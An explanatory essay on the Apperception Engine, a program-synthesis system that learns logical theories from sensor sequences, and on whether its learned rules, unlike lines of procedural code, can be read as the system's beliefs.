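# Reading a learned rule set as a system's beliefs, and why procedural programs resist that reading

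## The claim and the terms it rests on

Program synthesis is the automatic construction of computer programs from a description of what they should do. In one branch, the description is a record of observations, such as which of two lights was on at each moment, and the task is to find a short program that reproduces the record and predicts what comes next. That program may be a set of general rules in a logical language, or it may be a procedure, meaning a sequence of commands. Richard Evans, a computer scientist who built one such system at DeepMind and Imperial College London, and several colleagues argue that people can read each learned rule as one of the system's beliefs but cannot read a line of a procedure that way.

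A light flips at every tick of a clock. A rule about it might be that whatever is on will be off at the next step. A procedural program for the same light might contain `x := 1 - x`, a command to replace the number stored under the name x with one minus that number, so that 1 becomes 0 and 0 becomes 1. Could either the rule or the command be false?

The rule is false if the light comes on and stays on for two steps, and anyone watching the light can find that out without running a program. The command `x := 1 - x` can't be false, whatever the light does, because it is not an assertion about the light or anything else. A programmer can choose the wrong command or put it in the wrong place, and then the program's output won't match the light. People can also make assertions about the command, such as "running this line flips x" or "the light flips whenever x does". Those are true or false,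 but they are not part of the command.

The command can switch the light on or off, but the rule covers only switching it off, so under a theory with that rule alone, the light would go off and stay off. Matching the command takes a second rule, that whatever is off will be on at the next step. If rules are beliefs, this one short command corresponds to two beliefs.

### Where the claim comes from

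Evans's system is the Apperception Engine, which takes a sequence of sensor readings and constructs rules and starting facts that together reproduce it. *Making sense of sensory input* (Evans, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2019), a preprint that became a journal article in 2021, makes the claim about beliefs in two sentences. They appear in its survey of related systems, where it compares the engine with an earlier program by Ellis, Solar-Lezama and Tenenbaum, in *Unsupervised Learning by Program Synthesis*.

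Ellis's system and the Apperception Engine both learn from unlabelled data, favour short programs, and work out starting conditions as well as the program itself. Ellis's system also produces programs that a person can read. But it writes them in a different imperative language for each domain (one for reproducing two-dimensional pictures, another for learning how English verbs change their form), while the Apperception Engine uses a single logical language for all domains. Evans and colleagues write that an individual rule or constraint in that logical language "can be interpreted as a belief of the synthesising agent", but that a single line in an imperative program "cannot be interpreted as a belief". The only reason they give there is that the rule or constraint has a "truth-conditional interpretation".

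The longer version is in Evans's doctoral thesis, *Kant's Cognitive Architecture* (2020). Evans describes a procedure as "a recipe for getting something done", and a clause (a rule in the logical language) as a claim about how the world is. He grants that a procedural program may be just as easy to read as a logic program, and easier for the many people who know procedural languages better. But he denies that it divides into parts that each state how things are, a property he calls "declarative decomposability".

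The claim also doesn't depend on what a system can learn. A cellular automaton is a row of cells, each set to 0 or 1, and each cell's next value depends on its own current value and its neighbours'. Evans and colleagues had the Apperception Engine learn such automata as sets of logical rules. *Synthesis of Procedural Models for Deterministic Transition Systems* (2023) describes synthesising procedural programs for four of them from 20 transitions of a 19-cell row that starts with three ones in the middle, and testing on 100 transitions of 99-cell rows. The tasks differed in detail (in one version the Apperception Engine also had to work out which cells were neighbours), but both projects captured the same type of regularity, one in rules and the other in commands. If only the rules can count as beliefs, the reason must be the form of the program.

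### Beliefs and truth conditions

*Belief* (Mandelbaum and Ballarini, 2025) defines belief as "the attitude we have when we regard something as true". This is broader than the everyday word suggests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that believing something need not involve thinking about it, since an adult can think about only a few of their beliefs at once. Its examples are ordinary beliefs, such as that we have heads or that a coffee mug is on the desk. So a rule in a computer's memory is not disqualified as a belief just because nothing is using it at the moment.

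Philosophers class belief as a propositional attitude, a relation between a thinker and a proposition, such as the proposition that the mug is on the desk. A truth condition is the way the world has to be for a sentence or a belief to be true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* gives the standard formula: a belief that *a* is *F* is true if and only if *a* is *F*. Someone can understand a truth condition without knowing whether the world meets it. For example, a person who can't get into a locked room still understands what would make "The light in the locked room is on" true.

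To ask whether machines have beliefs, we need a definition of belief that doesn't assume a human mind. A workable one is a state of a system that represents something as being so, can be true or false, and helps guide what the system infers or does. Some beliefs are particular, about a named thing at a given time, such as the belief that light *a* is on now. Others are general, about all things of a kind or all times, such as the belief that whatever is on will be off next.

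### Rules, facts and commands

The Apperception Engine's language has a notation for both kinds. A predicate is a symbol for a property or a relation, such as `on`. Put a name in its brackets and the result is a ground atom, `on(a)`, the simplest sentence the language has. Put a variable there instead, `on(X)`, and the result is not yet true or false, since nothing settles which thing X is. A rule settles it by covering everything. In

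`on(X) ⊃– off(X)`

the hooked arrow means "at the next step", and the whole line means that for every object X, if X is on now, X will be off at the next step. Evans and colleagues call this a causal rule. A static rule has a plain arrow and concerns a single moment: if these things hold, this other thing holds too. A constraint is a general statement that certain facts exclude each other or that exactly one of them holds, for instance that every light is either on or off and never both. A theory, in their sense, consists of a vocabulary, some ground atoms describing the start, the rules and the constraints.

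The language doesn't allow names in rules or constraints, so every rule and constraint the engine learns is general. It can't produce a rule about light *a* alone, for example. The sentence about beliefs mentions only rules and constraints, so it covers general beliefs but not particular ones. Ground atoms would be the natural candidates for particular beliefs.

A language of this sort is declarative. Its programs consist of sentences that state facts and rules, and a separate, fixed program called an interpreter applies the rules to the facts. A procedural, or imperative, program is a sequence of commands that specify what the computer does and in what order. Program synthesis can produce either kind. In supervised synthesis, the synthesiser receives pairs of inputs and outputs and looks for a program that turns each input into its output. In unsupervised synthesis, which the Apperception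 Engine uses, it receives only a sequence of observations and looks for a theory that generates a history of the world containing them.

### The argument in steps

Evans doesn't number his premises, but the reasoning comes to this:

1. A belief is something that can be true or false.
2. Each rule or constraint in a learned theory has a truth condition of its own.
3. A command in a procedural program has no truth condition.
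4. So a command cannot be a belief, and of the two only the rule can be.

Premise 1 is nearly uncontroversial. Ordinary grammar offers some support for premise 3. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, beliefs resemble declarative sentences, while desires resemble commands. A command can be carried out or ignored, and a desire can be satisfied or frustrated, but this doesn't make either one true or false.

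Premise 2 needs more care because of the words "of its own". *Making sense of raw input* (Evans, Bošnjak, Buesing and colleagues, 2021) concedes that what a clause means depends on the clauses around it. In the engine's language, every fact persists until an incompatible fact replaces it, and only a constraint can make two facts incompatible. In the flipping-light example, if the constraint that nothing is both on and off is removed, the rule `on(X) ⊃– off(X)` no longer switches anything off. It adds `off(a)` to the next state while `on(a)` persists. The rule is unchanged, but "off" no longer excludes "on". Evans and his co-authors reply that once the surrounding clauses are in place, each clause still has "a unique meaning as a particular claim about the world". That seems right, but it means that the truth condition belongs to a rule within a theory, and someone who copied out the rule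 by itself might lose part of its meaning.

If all three premises hold, the negative half of the conclusion follows: whatever lacks a truth condition is not a belief. The positive half is weaker than it sounds, because Premise 1 states only a necessary condition for being a belief. Showing that rules meet it removes one objection to calling them beliefs but doesn't establish that they are. A line in a railway timetable, for example, has a truth condition without being a belief. Hope and doubt are also propositional attitudes, according to the classification in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, so two engineers can consider the same proposition, that the light will be off at the next step, while one believes it and the other merely hopes it is true.

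The engine searches over possible theories and keeps roughly the shortest one that explains the observations. A rule that appears only in a rejected theory has as good a truth condition as a rule in the chosen theory. Nobody would want to call the rejected rule a belief of the system, so the truth condition can't be what distinguishes the two rules.

The claim therefore depends on what "can be interpreted as" means. If it means that nothing about a rule's form prevents us from calling it a belief, the argument supports the claim. If it means that the system believes what its rules state, the argument is incomplete until we settle three questions. The first is which parts of a theory have truth conditions, since a theory also contains a vocabulary and starting facts. The second is what role a stored sentence must play in a system to count as believed. The third is whose meaning the sentence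 carries, because `on` is an English word to the engineer reading the output but may be only a symbol in the machine.

### Reading lines and reading whole programs

Reading beliefs off a program can also mean different things. One way, the line-by-line reading, is to take each separately written unit (a rule, a constraint or a statement) as one belief. This comes naturally to Evans, who follows the philosopher Jerry Fodor in assuming in his thesis that beliefs are sentences in a symbolic "language of thought". Evans takes this language to be something like the engine's own but more expressive. On that view, a program made of sentences is the obvious place to look for beliefs.

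The other way, the whole-program reading, ascribes beliefs to a system based on what its program does as a whole, and doesn't require any line of the code to be true or false. For example, a controller might run `x := 1 - x` at every tick and open a shutter whenever x is 1, because its builders want the shutter open while a light is on. An observer might reasonably say that the controller believes the light is on when it opens the shutter, and that it expects the light to flip. If the light got stuck one day, the observer could even say that the controller was mistaken.

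Evans's 2019 paper denies that a line of a procedure can be a belief, and his thesis also denies that an entire procedure can be a judgement, but neither rules out that the system running the procedure has beliefs. Discussing models that represent states in symbols but compute the change from one state to the next with a neural network, Evans and colleagues complain that people cannot understand "why it thinks there is a transition from this state to that". They write "thinks" even though the network's weights contain no rule that anyone could read as a belief about transitions. Perhaps that is only a manner of speaking, but then one would want to know why the same word is more than that when the transitions come from rules.

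A defender of the whole-program reading can accept everything Evans says about `x := 1 - x` and still attribute beliefs to the controller. The remaining disagreement is about what that attribution rests on. A reader of the learned theory can point to the sentence that turned out false when the light got stuck. A programmer can find the line to change in the controller, but has to infer from its behaviour and purpose which false belief about the light to attribute to it, and more than one answer may fit.

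## How a theory is learned from a sequence of observations

The Apperception Engine takes as input a sequence of states, one for each time step, and each state is a set of ground atoms. If `on(a)` is in the third set, sensor *a* read "on" at step 3. If a sensor gave no reading at some step, the set for that step has no atom about that sensor. An empty set means no sensor reported anything.

Evans and colleagues work through a record of two lights, *a* and *b*, over ten steps, with fourteen of the twenty possible readings present. The table shows these readings next to the states that one theory generates using three invented predicates, p1, p2 and p3.

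| Step | Recorded, *a* | Recorded, *b* | Theory, *a* | Theory, *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | – | p2, on | p1, on |
| 2 | off | on | p3, off | p2, on |
| 3 | on | off | p1, on | p3, off |
| 4 | on | on | p2, on | p1, on |
| 5 | – | on | p3, off | p2, on |
| 6 | on | off | p1, on | p3, off |
| 7 | on | on | p2, on | p1, on |
| 8 | off | on | p3, off | p2, on |
| 9 | on | – | p1, on | p3, off |
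| 10 | – | – | p2, on | p1, on |

In the recorded columns, each light is on for two steps and off for one, and *b* follows the same pattern as *a* one step later. A light's current reading doesn't determine its next one. For example, light *a* is on at steps 3 and 7, but it stays on at step 4 and goes off at step 8. A theory that treats each light separately therefore has to contain something that isn't in the record.

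### The theory and its trace

Evans and colleagues call a theory's vocabulary its type signature. It lists the types of things, the names of individual things, the predicates and the variables. The initial conditions are the facts that hold at step 1.

In the two-light theory, p1, p2 and p3 work like three positions of a dial, and each light has its own dial. The vocabulary also has a relation, `r`, between lights. The initial conditions are `p2(a)`, `p1(b)`, `r(a,b)` and `r(b,a)`, and there are six rules:

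```
p1(X) → on(X)
p1(X) ⊃– p2(X)
p2(X) → on(X)
p2(X) ⊃– p3(X)
p3(X) → off(X)
p3(X) ⊃– p1(X)
```

The three causal rules turn the dial one position per step, and the three static rules connect the position to what a sensor would read. The constraints require each light to be either on or off, but not both, to be in exactly one of the three positions, and to stand in the relation `r` to exactly one light.

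Running the theory produces its trace, an infinite sequence of states. Step 1 contains the initial conditions and whatever the static rules add, so both lights are on. To get step 2, the interpreter applies the causal rules to step 1, which gives `p3(a)` and `p2(b)`, and then the static rules, which give `off(a)` and `on(b)`. Facts from step 1 also persist unless something in step 2 excludes them, which Evans and colleagues call the frame axiom. So `r(a,b)` and `r(b,a)` carry over, but `off(a)` replaces `on(a)`. The frame axiom keeps theories short because they need rules only for what changes.

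The state at step 4 is the same as at step 1. Each state depends only on the one before it, so the trace repeats every three steps from then on. Every trace eventually loops, because a finite vocabulary allows only finitely many states. The engine can therefore check an infinite trace by checking a finite part of it. The paper's theorem is slightly too strong, because it states that every trace returns to its first state, and a trace in which a light goes off and stays off never does.

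A theory explains a record if its trace covers the record, meaning that each recorded set is a subset of the matching state in the trace. The trace can contain more than the record, so it can fill gaps. In the example, it adds that both lights were on at step 1, *a* was off at step 5, *b* was off at step 9, and both will be on at step 10. The same run of the theory fills in past, intermediate and future states, so predicting step 10 needs no separate mechanism.

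### What else a theory has to satisfy

Requiring a theory only to cover the record is too weak. Suppose the task doesn't include the constraint that on and off exclude each other. Then a theory with no rules can have `on(a)` and `off(a)` both true forever, and it will cover any record of light *a*. Evans and colleagues therefore supply constraints on the observed predicates as part of the task, together with a starting vocabulary. In the two-light case, the engine starts with the constraint that a light can't be both on and off rather than discovering it.

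They also require the theory to be unified, in a sense they take from Kant, and they spell this out as four conditions:

- Spatial unity: in every state, a chain of relations connects any two objects. The relations needn't be spatial in the ordinary sense, and in the two-light theory `r` is there only to meet this condition.
- Conceptual unity: every predicate appears in some constraint.
- Static unity: every state satisfies all the constraints and static rules.
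- Temporal unity: the causal rules link each state to the next. Any trace meets this condition automatically, given how the interpreter builds it.

A theory can meet these conditions and still be useless because it only memorises the observations. Evans and colleagues prove that every well-formed task has at least one unified theory, which they construct by brute force, with a new predicate for each object at each moment. For a single light that flips over seven steps, the resulting theory fits perfectly but has seven invented predicates and thirteen rules, though two rules would be enough.

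The engine deals with this by preferring short theories. It measures a theory's length by adding the number of ground atoms in its initial conditions to the number of atoms in its rules, and it looks for the shortest theory. The six-rule theory has length 16, with four initial atoms and two atoms in each rule. A rival theory adds a third, unseen light *c*, arranges the three lights in a circle, and has each light take on the state its neighbour had a step earlier. It needs six initial atoms but only two rules, for a length of 12. In another, of length 17, the two sensors move around a ring of three unseen cells, two black and one white, and read "on" over a black cell.

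All three theories give the same readings for *a* and *b* at every step, so watching the two lights for longer could not decide between them. They disagree only about what produces the readings: a hidden dial in each light, a hidden third light, or hidden cells. The engine would choose the third light because that theory takes the fewest symbols to write down. If we read the rules as the system's beliefs, then a count of symbols determined which of the three theories it believes.

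### How the engine searches

There are infinitely many possible theories, so the engine divides them up by template. A template is a vocabulary plus limits on the number of static rules, the number of causal rules, and the number of conditions in any one rule. The engine starts with a simple template and moves on to larger ones, which might add an invented predicate, an invented object or another variable. For each template, it finds the shortest unified theory that covers the observations, if there is one. It keeps searching after it finds one, because a larger template sometimes allows a shorter theory. When time runs out, it returns the shortest theory found so far.

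The search within a template uses answer set programming, a kind of logic programming in which the programmer describes the conditions a solution must meet and a general solver looks for one. Here the description includes an interpreter that computes the trace of any candidate theory. The interpreter takes each candidate rule as data, in the form of a few facts that record which atoms are its conditions and which is its conclusion. The solver, clingo, chooses the initial conditions, the rules and any extra constraints all at once. It discards combinations whose trace misses a reading or breaks a unity condition, and minimises the cost among the rest. An ordinary logic program derives consequences from given facts and rules, whereas here the solver is given only some of the consequences and must find both the facts and the rules.

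The six-rule theory is an illustration. When Evans and colleagues ran the engine on the two-light record, the first theory it found had two invented predicates and four rules:

```
p2(X) → on(X)
p2(X) ⊃– p1(X)
p1(X) ∧ on(X) ⊃– off(X)
p1(X) ∧ off(X) ⊃– p2(X)
```

A light in p2 is on. At the next step it moves to p1 and stays on because nothing has switched it off; no rule keeps it on. One step later it goes off, and then it returns to p2. So part of the two-on, one-off pattern comes from the frame axiom, which is built into the interpreter and is the same for every theory.

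Later in the same run, the engine found a theory with an invented third sensor. By the paper's definition, this theory and the four-rule one both have a length of 15. The theory with the invented sensor is 3 longer than the hand-written version with a third light because the starting template included a "grid" object and so required a fact linking each sensor to it. A theory's length, and potentially which theory is chosen, depends partly on the vocabulary people supplied at the start.

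### How well it predicts

Evans, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Apperception Engine*, tested the engine on 356 tasks in five domains, with a limit of four hours per task on a desktop computer:

- Cellular automata: eleven cells in a circle, for each of the 256 possible sets of update rules in which a cell depends on itself and its two neighbours.
- Music: 20 drum rhythms and 10 nursery tunes, with one sensor for each drum or note and four levels of loudness.
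- Letter sequences: 30 puzzles of the kind found in intelligence tests, such as *b, a, b, b, b, b, b, c, b, b, d*, some from Douglas Hofstadter's *Seek Whence* collection and some from a test called the C-test.
- Binding: automata that light sensors and touch sensors register at once, so that the engine has to work out that different sensors are attached to the same cell.
- Occlusion: objects that cross a grid at different speeds and sometimes hide one another from the sensors. The engine has to say where the hidden ones are.

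In the first four domains, the test was to predict the final step. A task counted as solved only if every held-out value was right, so a random guess at the last row of an automaton would succeed about once in 2,000 tries.

| Domain | Mean input (bits) | Engine | Constant guess | Repeat last state | Feed-forward network | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cellular automata | 154 | 97.3% | 8.6% | 29.2% | 15.5% | 3.3% |
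| Music | 214 | 73.3% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Letter sequences | 28 | 76.7% | 26.7% | 33.3% | 17.9% | 18.7% |
| Binding | 266 | 85.0% | – | – | – | – |
| Occlusion | 109 | 90.0% | – | – | – | – |

Evans and colleagues point out why the neural networks did badly. The engine sees only one sequence per task, so to keep the comparison fair, each network was trained only on that sequence, a few hundred bits at most. On automata and letters, both networks did worse than repeating the last state. The result shows how much the engine can learn from very little data, but not what networks can do with normal amounts of training. It also doesn't apply to today's large models, which have been trained on enormous amounts of text before they are given such a puzzle.

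The claim that the engine reached "human-level performance" on the letter sequences is also imprecise, because the human and engine scores come from different sets of problems. The human results Evans and colleagues cite are from 25 students on a set of *Seek Whence* problems known as the "Blackburn dozen", whereas the engine's score is for a mixed set of 30.

For each domain, the engine also received a sequence of templates designed for it. Evans and colleagues note that its general procedure would eventually reach the same templates, but more slowly. The engine was given the order of the alphabet and of the loudness levels, the pairs of adjacent notes, and the layout of the occlusion grid. For the automata, it was not given the pairs of neighbouring cells, though its first template included an unused relation, `r`, between cells.

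The engine's use of that relation to learn the automaton known as Rule 110 is probably the most impressive result in the paper. The standard description of Rule 110 lists eight cases, but the engine found two causal rules. An off cell turns on if its right neighbour is on, and an on cell turns off if both its neighbours are on. The frame axiom covers every other case. The initial conditions contain eleven facts using `r`, which arrange the cells in the correct circle. Evans and colleagues explain `r(X,Y)` as meaning that Y is immediately to the right of X, but in the learned facts, such as `r(c2,c1)`, Y is on the left. The slip doesn't affect the predictions, because the engine never uses the English explanation.

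In music, all eight failures happened because the engine ran out of time or memory before it found a unified theory. On the automata it always found one, but in seven of the 256 cases the theory fitted every recorded step and then mispredicted the final step. On the letters, the engine ran out of time or memory four times and made a wrong prediction three times. A theory that fits the whole record but makes a wrong prediction is at least partly false of the system that produced the record.

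Evans and colleagues also compared the engine with ILASP, then a leading system for inductive logic programming, the branch of machine learning that learns logical rules from examples. ILASP could solve the two-light task but ran out of memory on the automata, the music and the letters. For one automaton with eleven cells, the solver's expanded program took 83 megabytes in the engine's encoding and 6,464 megabytes in ILASP's. ILASP writes out every rule that might be in the answer as a separate clause that can be switched on or off, and the number of these clauses grows rapidly as rules get longer. The engine avoids this by storing rules as data that a single interpreter applies.

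### Which ingredients matter

To find out what the unity conditions contribute, Evans and colleagues switched off parts of the system and ran the tests again.

| Version | Cellular automata | Music | Letter sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 97.3% | 73.3% | 76.7% |
| Without conceptual unity | 5.3% | 0.0% | 6.7% |
| Without spatial unity | 95.7% | 73.3% | 73.3% |
| Without the preference for short theories | 96.7% | 56.6% | 73.3% |

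Results collapse in the second row for the same reason that the flipping-light rule failed without its constraint. Old facts are never removed, so they accumulate from state to state and soon carry no information. This language therefore needs exclusion between predicates. The result is weaker evidence for the general claim that making sense of the world requires conceptual unity, since a language without the frame axiom might not need these constraints in the same way.

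Removing spatial unity had a much smaller effect. The engine solved four fewer of the 256 automata tasks and one fewer of the 30 letter puzzles. Evans and colleagues write that performance "deteriorates noticeably" when they remove each unity condition, but they report removing only two of the four, and only one of those removals made a large difference. They also concede that spatial unity may be unnecessary in some domains.

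Dropping the preference for short theories made a difference mainly in music. This is a little surprising, because it is easy to write a theory that just memorises the observations. The templates start small, so the first theory the engine finds is usually short anyway, which is probably why the preference mattered so little elsewhere.

### Learning from raw images

The method described so far requires someone to sort the input into categories like "on" and "off" beforehand. Evans, Bošnjak and colleagues (2021) removed that requirement in *Making sense of raw input* by putting a neural network in front of the engine to map raw input to predicates. The solver finds the network's weights and the theory's rules at the same time.

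Ordinary networks have continuous weights, which a logic solver can't handle. The researchers used a binary network, in which every weight and signal is 0 or 1 and a unit fires if at least half of its inputs match its weights. A network like this can be written as a logic program, so clingo can search for weights and rules together.

If the network puts every input in the same class, nothing ever seems to change and the theory needs no rules. To penalise this, the scoring minimises the size of the theory plus, for each observation, the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct inputs in its class. Take the sequence *ababab*, where *a* appears as either 00 or 01 and *b* as either 10 or 11. A network that separates the two letters needs a theory of size 5 (one starting fact and two rules), and each of the six observations adds 1 because each class has two members, for a total of 11. A network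 that uses a single class needs a theory of size 1, but each observation adds 2 because the class has four members, for a total of 13. The finer classification therefore scores better, and although the two would tie after four observations, its lead grows with each one after that.

The main test was Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a man pushes blocks around a grid. The input was a sequence of 20-by-20-pixel black-and-white images with random pixels flipped, each paired with the player's move. The solver had to sort 5-by-5 patches of the image into types of object and find rules for how the objects move. When the network could tell that a patch showed a block but not which one, the engine received a disjunction ("block 2 or block 3 is here") and had to use the theory to determine which block it was.

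Given one trajectory of 17 steps and a limit of 48 hours, the engine found a theory with twelve rules. Four describe how the man moves, four define invented predicates for pushing a block in each direction, and four describe what happens to the pushed block. Evans and colleagues report that these rules are provably correct for Sokoban boards of any size with any number of blocks. They wanted exact rules because small errors add up when a program plans ahead. A model that is 99% accurate at each step has about a 37% chance of getting through 100 steps without a mistake.

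However, the researchers gave the engine the boundaries of the grid cells, which they call "a substantial piece of information", and the theory covers the effects of moves but not which moves are allowed. It has no rule that a block won't move if another block is behind it.

In another experiment, the researchers replaced the symbols in ten number sequences with handwritten digits, many of them deliberately ambiguous, and used a network already trained to recognise digits. In one sequence, the network rated the fifteenth image as more likely a 6 than a 1. The engine classified it as a 1 because the short theory that fitted the rest of the sequence required a 1 there. So the theory can both predict what comes next and change how the system classifies its input. The method worked with a few ambiguous images per sequence, but accuracy fell badly when sequences averaging about twelve images contained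 ten ambiguous ones.

### Other rule learners, and the limits

Two other systems closely resemble the engine. *Theory learning as stochastic search in the language of thought* (Ullman, Goodman and Tenenbaum, 2012) describes a program that explains a set of facts with a few rules and some invented predicates. For example, it can reduce facts about fathers, husbands and grandfathers to the predicates *parent*, *spouse*, *male* and *female*. According to Evans and colleagues, the program deals with a single state, so it has no rules about change. It also needs hand-written patterns for its rules, and it searches by random modification, which rarely reaches the best theory. *Learning from interpretation transition* (Inoue, Ribeiro and Sakama, 2014) describes a system that learns rules about change from pairs of states before and after a step. It can learn rules containing "not", which the engine's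 language lacks, but it doesn't invent hidden properties or initial conditions. For cellular automata, it must be given the neighbours of each cell. Later versions learn probabilistic rules, use several past states instead of one, and handle noisy or continuous data.

The published engine has limits that affect how much we can conclude from it. Its rules are deterministic, and its input must already be divided into discrete categories, except in the version that takes raw images. In the basic version, the theory must explain every reading, including any that are wrong. Evans and colleagues also built a tolerant version that can leave readings unexplained at a penalty. On ten simple sequences, it kept 88% accuracy with up to 30% of the readings mislabelled. But it needs records of about thirty steps, where the basic version needs ten. Given the ten-step record of the two lights, it returns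 a theory with no rules and leaves all fourteen readings unexplained.

The hardest limit is the size of the problem. The average input was under 300 bits in all five domains, yet the binding and occlusion tasks still took more than two hours each on average. The solver has to consider every way of assigning objects to variables, and the number of assignments is the number of objects raised to the power of the number of variables. With eleven cells and three variables, each rule already has 1,331 assignments at each step. The engine also starts every task from scratch. Evans and colleagues propose to build larger theories gradually by having the engine store what it learns on one task as background knowledge for the next. They had already tried this on a small scale, with the engine learning the order of the alphabet on an easy task and then reusing it on harder ones.

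## Which parts of a learned theory can be read as beliefs

The six-rule theory of the two lights is small enough that we can try to translate each part into English. Its invented predicates p1, p2 and p3 have no English names, so we will call them "position 1", "position 2" and "position 3", without claiming to know what, if anything, they mean to the system.

| Part | Example | In English | Reading |
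|---|---|---|---|
| Causal rule | `p2(X) ⊃– p3(X)` | Any light in position 2 will be in position 3 at the next step | General belief |
| Static rule | `p3(X) → off(X)` | Any light in position 3 is off | General belief |
| Constraint | exactly one of `on(X)`, `off(X)` | Every light is on or off, and never both | General belief |
| Initial condition | `p2(a)` | Light *a* is in position 2 at step 1 | Particular belief about the start |
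| State of the trace | `off(a)` in state 2 | Light *a* is off at step 2 | Particular belief about that step |
| Type signature | `a`, `on`, `sensor` | No sentence | Vocabulary |
| Interpreter | the program that applies the rules | No sentence about lights | Not a belief |

Evans reads theories in much this way in his thesis. Discussing Sokoban, he writes that a reader can tell which objects the system has posited, what it "thinks" is the case at a given moment, and which general dynamics it "believes" hold everywhere. So in practice he also counts facts about single moments as beliefs, though his sentence about rules and constraints doesn't include them.

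An atom such as `off(a)` doesn't specify a time step. It is true at some steps and false at others, so it can be read as a belief only when paired with a step. For initial conditions the step is always 1, and for everything else the interpreter attaches the step number. The theory doesn't mark any step as the present, though, and it contains no count of the steps so far. The system needs that count to get from "light *a* is off at step 5" to "light *a* is off now".

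The type signature is a list of words, and a word by itself is neither true nor false. *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* (Fagin and Halpern, 1985) develops a logic in which, roughly, an agent has to be aware of a concept before it can have beliefs about it. The signature determines which concepts the system has. A system with the six-rule theory has no name for a third light, so it can't express any belief about one. Still, the list functions partly as a belief, because "for every X" in a rule means every object on the list. The theory therefore excludes a third light, although no line in it states that there are only two.

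### General rules and a single starting state

Rules cannot name individual objects, so every term in a rule is a variable, and the interpreter substitutes every suitable object for it at every step. If two lights have the same properties and stand in the same relations, the rules must treat them the same way. Evans writes that the system is "doomed to generalise". He takes the ban on names from Kant, who held that all judgements are universal.

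A rule about every X still applies when the objects change, which distinguishes it from a pair of beliefs about particular lights, though the two might look the same when there are only two lights. Evans and colleagues also define a version of the task in which one set of rules has to explain several sequences, each with its own starting facts. A rule that names *a* and *b* would be no use for a sequence about other lights.

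An invented predicate can get round the ban on names by doing the job of a name. If the initial conditions include `q(a)` and q is never true of anything else, any rule that starts with `q(X)` applies only to light *a*. The brute-force theory that memorises a single flipping light goes further and restricts rules to a single time step. Its rule `p5(X) → on(X)` has the form of a general law, but only one light ever satisfies the condition, and only at step 5. So the ban on names makes rules general in form, but their generality in content comes mostly from the preference for short theories, since each predicate of this sort adds to the length.

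The stored theory contains few particular beliefs. The first state and the rules determine every later state, so storing later states would be redundant. The engine needs a first state because it posits hidden properties and must specify their initial values.

For the two lights, none of the four stored facts is about being on or off, and all of them concern step 1, when neither sensor gave a reading. The system therefore has to derive any belief about whether a light is on.

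### Stored beliefs and derived beliefs

A system could be said to believe everything it could derive, or only what it has derived. In the standard formal model of belief, which goes back to the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka, an agent believes every logical consequence of its beliefs. Levesque (1984), in *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief*, wrote that nobody had adequately characterised the kind of belief behind terms like "knowledge base", and he proposed a logic that separates explicit from implicit belief. Lorini and Romero, in *Decision Procedures for Epistemic Logic Exploiting Belief Bases*, define an agent's explicit beliefs as the facts in its belief base and its implicit beliefs as all the facts deducible from that base, which is an easy distinction to apply here.

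By that definition, the six-rule theory gives the system thirteen explicit beliefs (four starting facts, six rules and three constraints) and infinitely many implicit ones, such as that light *a* will be off at step 1,001. Because every trace eventually loops, a computer can always determine whether a theory implies such a fact.

Konolige (1984), in *A Deduction Model Of Belief and Its Logics*, offered a narrower account with robots in mind. An agent has some initial beliefs in an internal language, and a process that deduces some of their consequences but not necessarily all. The engine fits this description well, with the interpreter as the deductive process. While the engine is learning, the interpreter computes the trace only up to the last step of the record, so it stops at step 10. It also derives only facts about named objects, never new rules.

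The rules `p2(X) ⊃– p3(X)` and `p3(X) → off(X)` together imply that any light in position 2 will be off at the next step. A person who believed both rules would probably accept the combined rule at once. Because of the limit on rules, the interpreter never produces it, only instances of it, such as that light *a* is off at step 2. On Levesque's view the combined rule could count as an implicit belief, while on Konolige's the system doesn't believe it. Konolige's account seems better suited to a claim about what the system itself believes, because it ties belief to what the program can work out.

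It also fits how an engineer would check what the system expects at step 11, which is by running the six rules on paper. Kaplan and Schubert (2000) likewise use a finite computation to model belief beyond what an agent has explicitly learned, and they give conditions under which one agent can reason soundly about another's beliefs by simulating its mechanism in this way.

### Why the interpreter is not one more belief

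The engine could not make everything in it a belief by storing the interpreter's work as further sentences. Lewis Carroll, the logician who wrote *Alice in Wonderland*, explained why in a short dialogue published in 1895. According to Abeles and Moktefi (2017), nobody replied to it in Carroll's lifetime, but philosophers of logic now treat it as a classic.

In Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, the Tortoise accepts (A), that things that are equal to the same are equal to each other, and (B), that the two sides of this triangle are equal to the same. It challenges Achilles to make it accept (Z), that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles asks it to grant (C), that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants C but still doesn't accept Z. It says it would also have to grant (D), that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Achilles writes that down too, and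 months later they have reached step one thousand and one.

The same would happen with the lights. Let A be the rule `p2(X) ⊃– p3(X)`, B the fact that light *a* is in position 2 at step 1, and Z the conclusion that it is in position 3 at step 2. If we stored an extra sentence stating that A and B lead to Z, the list would be longer, but state 2 would still be empty until something acted on the list. The philosopher Peter Winch drew the lesson that learning to infer "is learning to do something".

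This point is easy to miss in the engine because its interpreter is itself a text, a short logic program written by Evans and colleagues. One of its clauses means roughly that if R is a causal rule whose conditions hold at step T, then R's conclusion holds at step T+1. This is Achilles's statement C, generalized to all causal rules. Like C, the clause produces no conclusions on its own. The solver, clingo, has to apply it, and clingo doesn't need another clause to do that.

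Evans mentions in a note that the philosopher Robert Brandom would go further. Brandom thinks that even the connections between concepts, such as that nothing is both red and blue, consist in what people do rather than in explicit rules. Carroll's regress doesn't show this, since the engine stores its connections between concepts as constraints and rules and works with only one unstored layer beneath them.

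### The frame axiom

The frame axiom, by which facts persist until something incompatible replaces them, is harder to classify. It is part of the interpreter, it is the same for every theory, and the engine never revises it. Yet it also seems to be about the world. If a causal rule is true and its conditions hold now, its conclusion will hold next, but the frame axiom doesn't guarantee a true conclusion. A system whose rules are all true and whose description of the present is accurate could still wrongly conclude that a light will stay on, if the bulb is about to burn out and none of the rules covers that.

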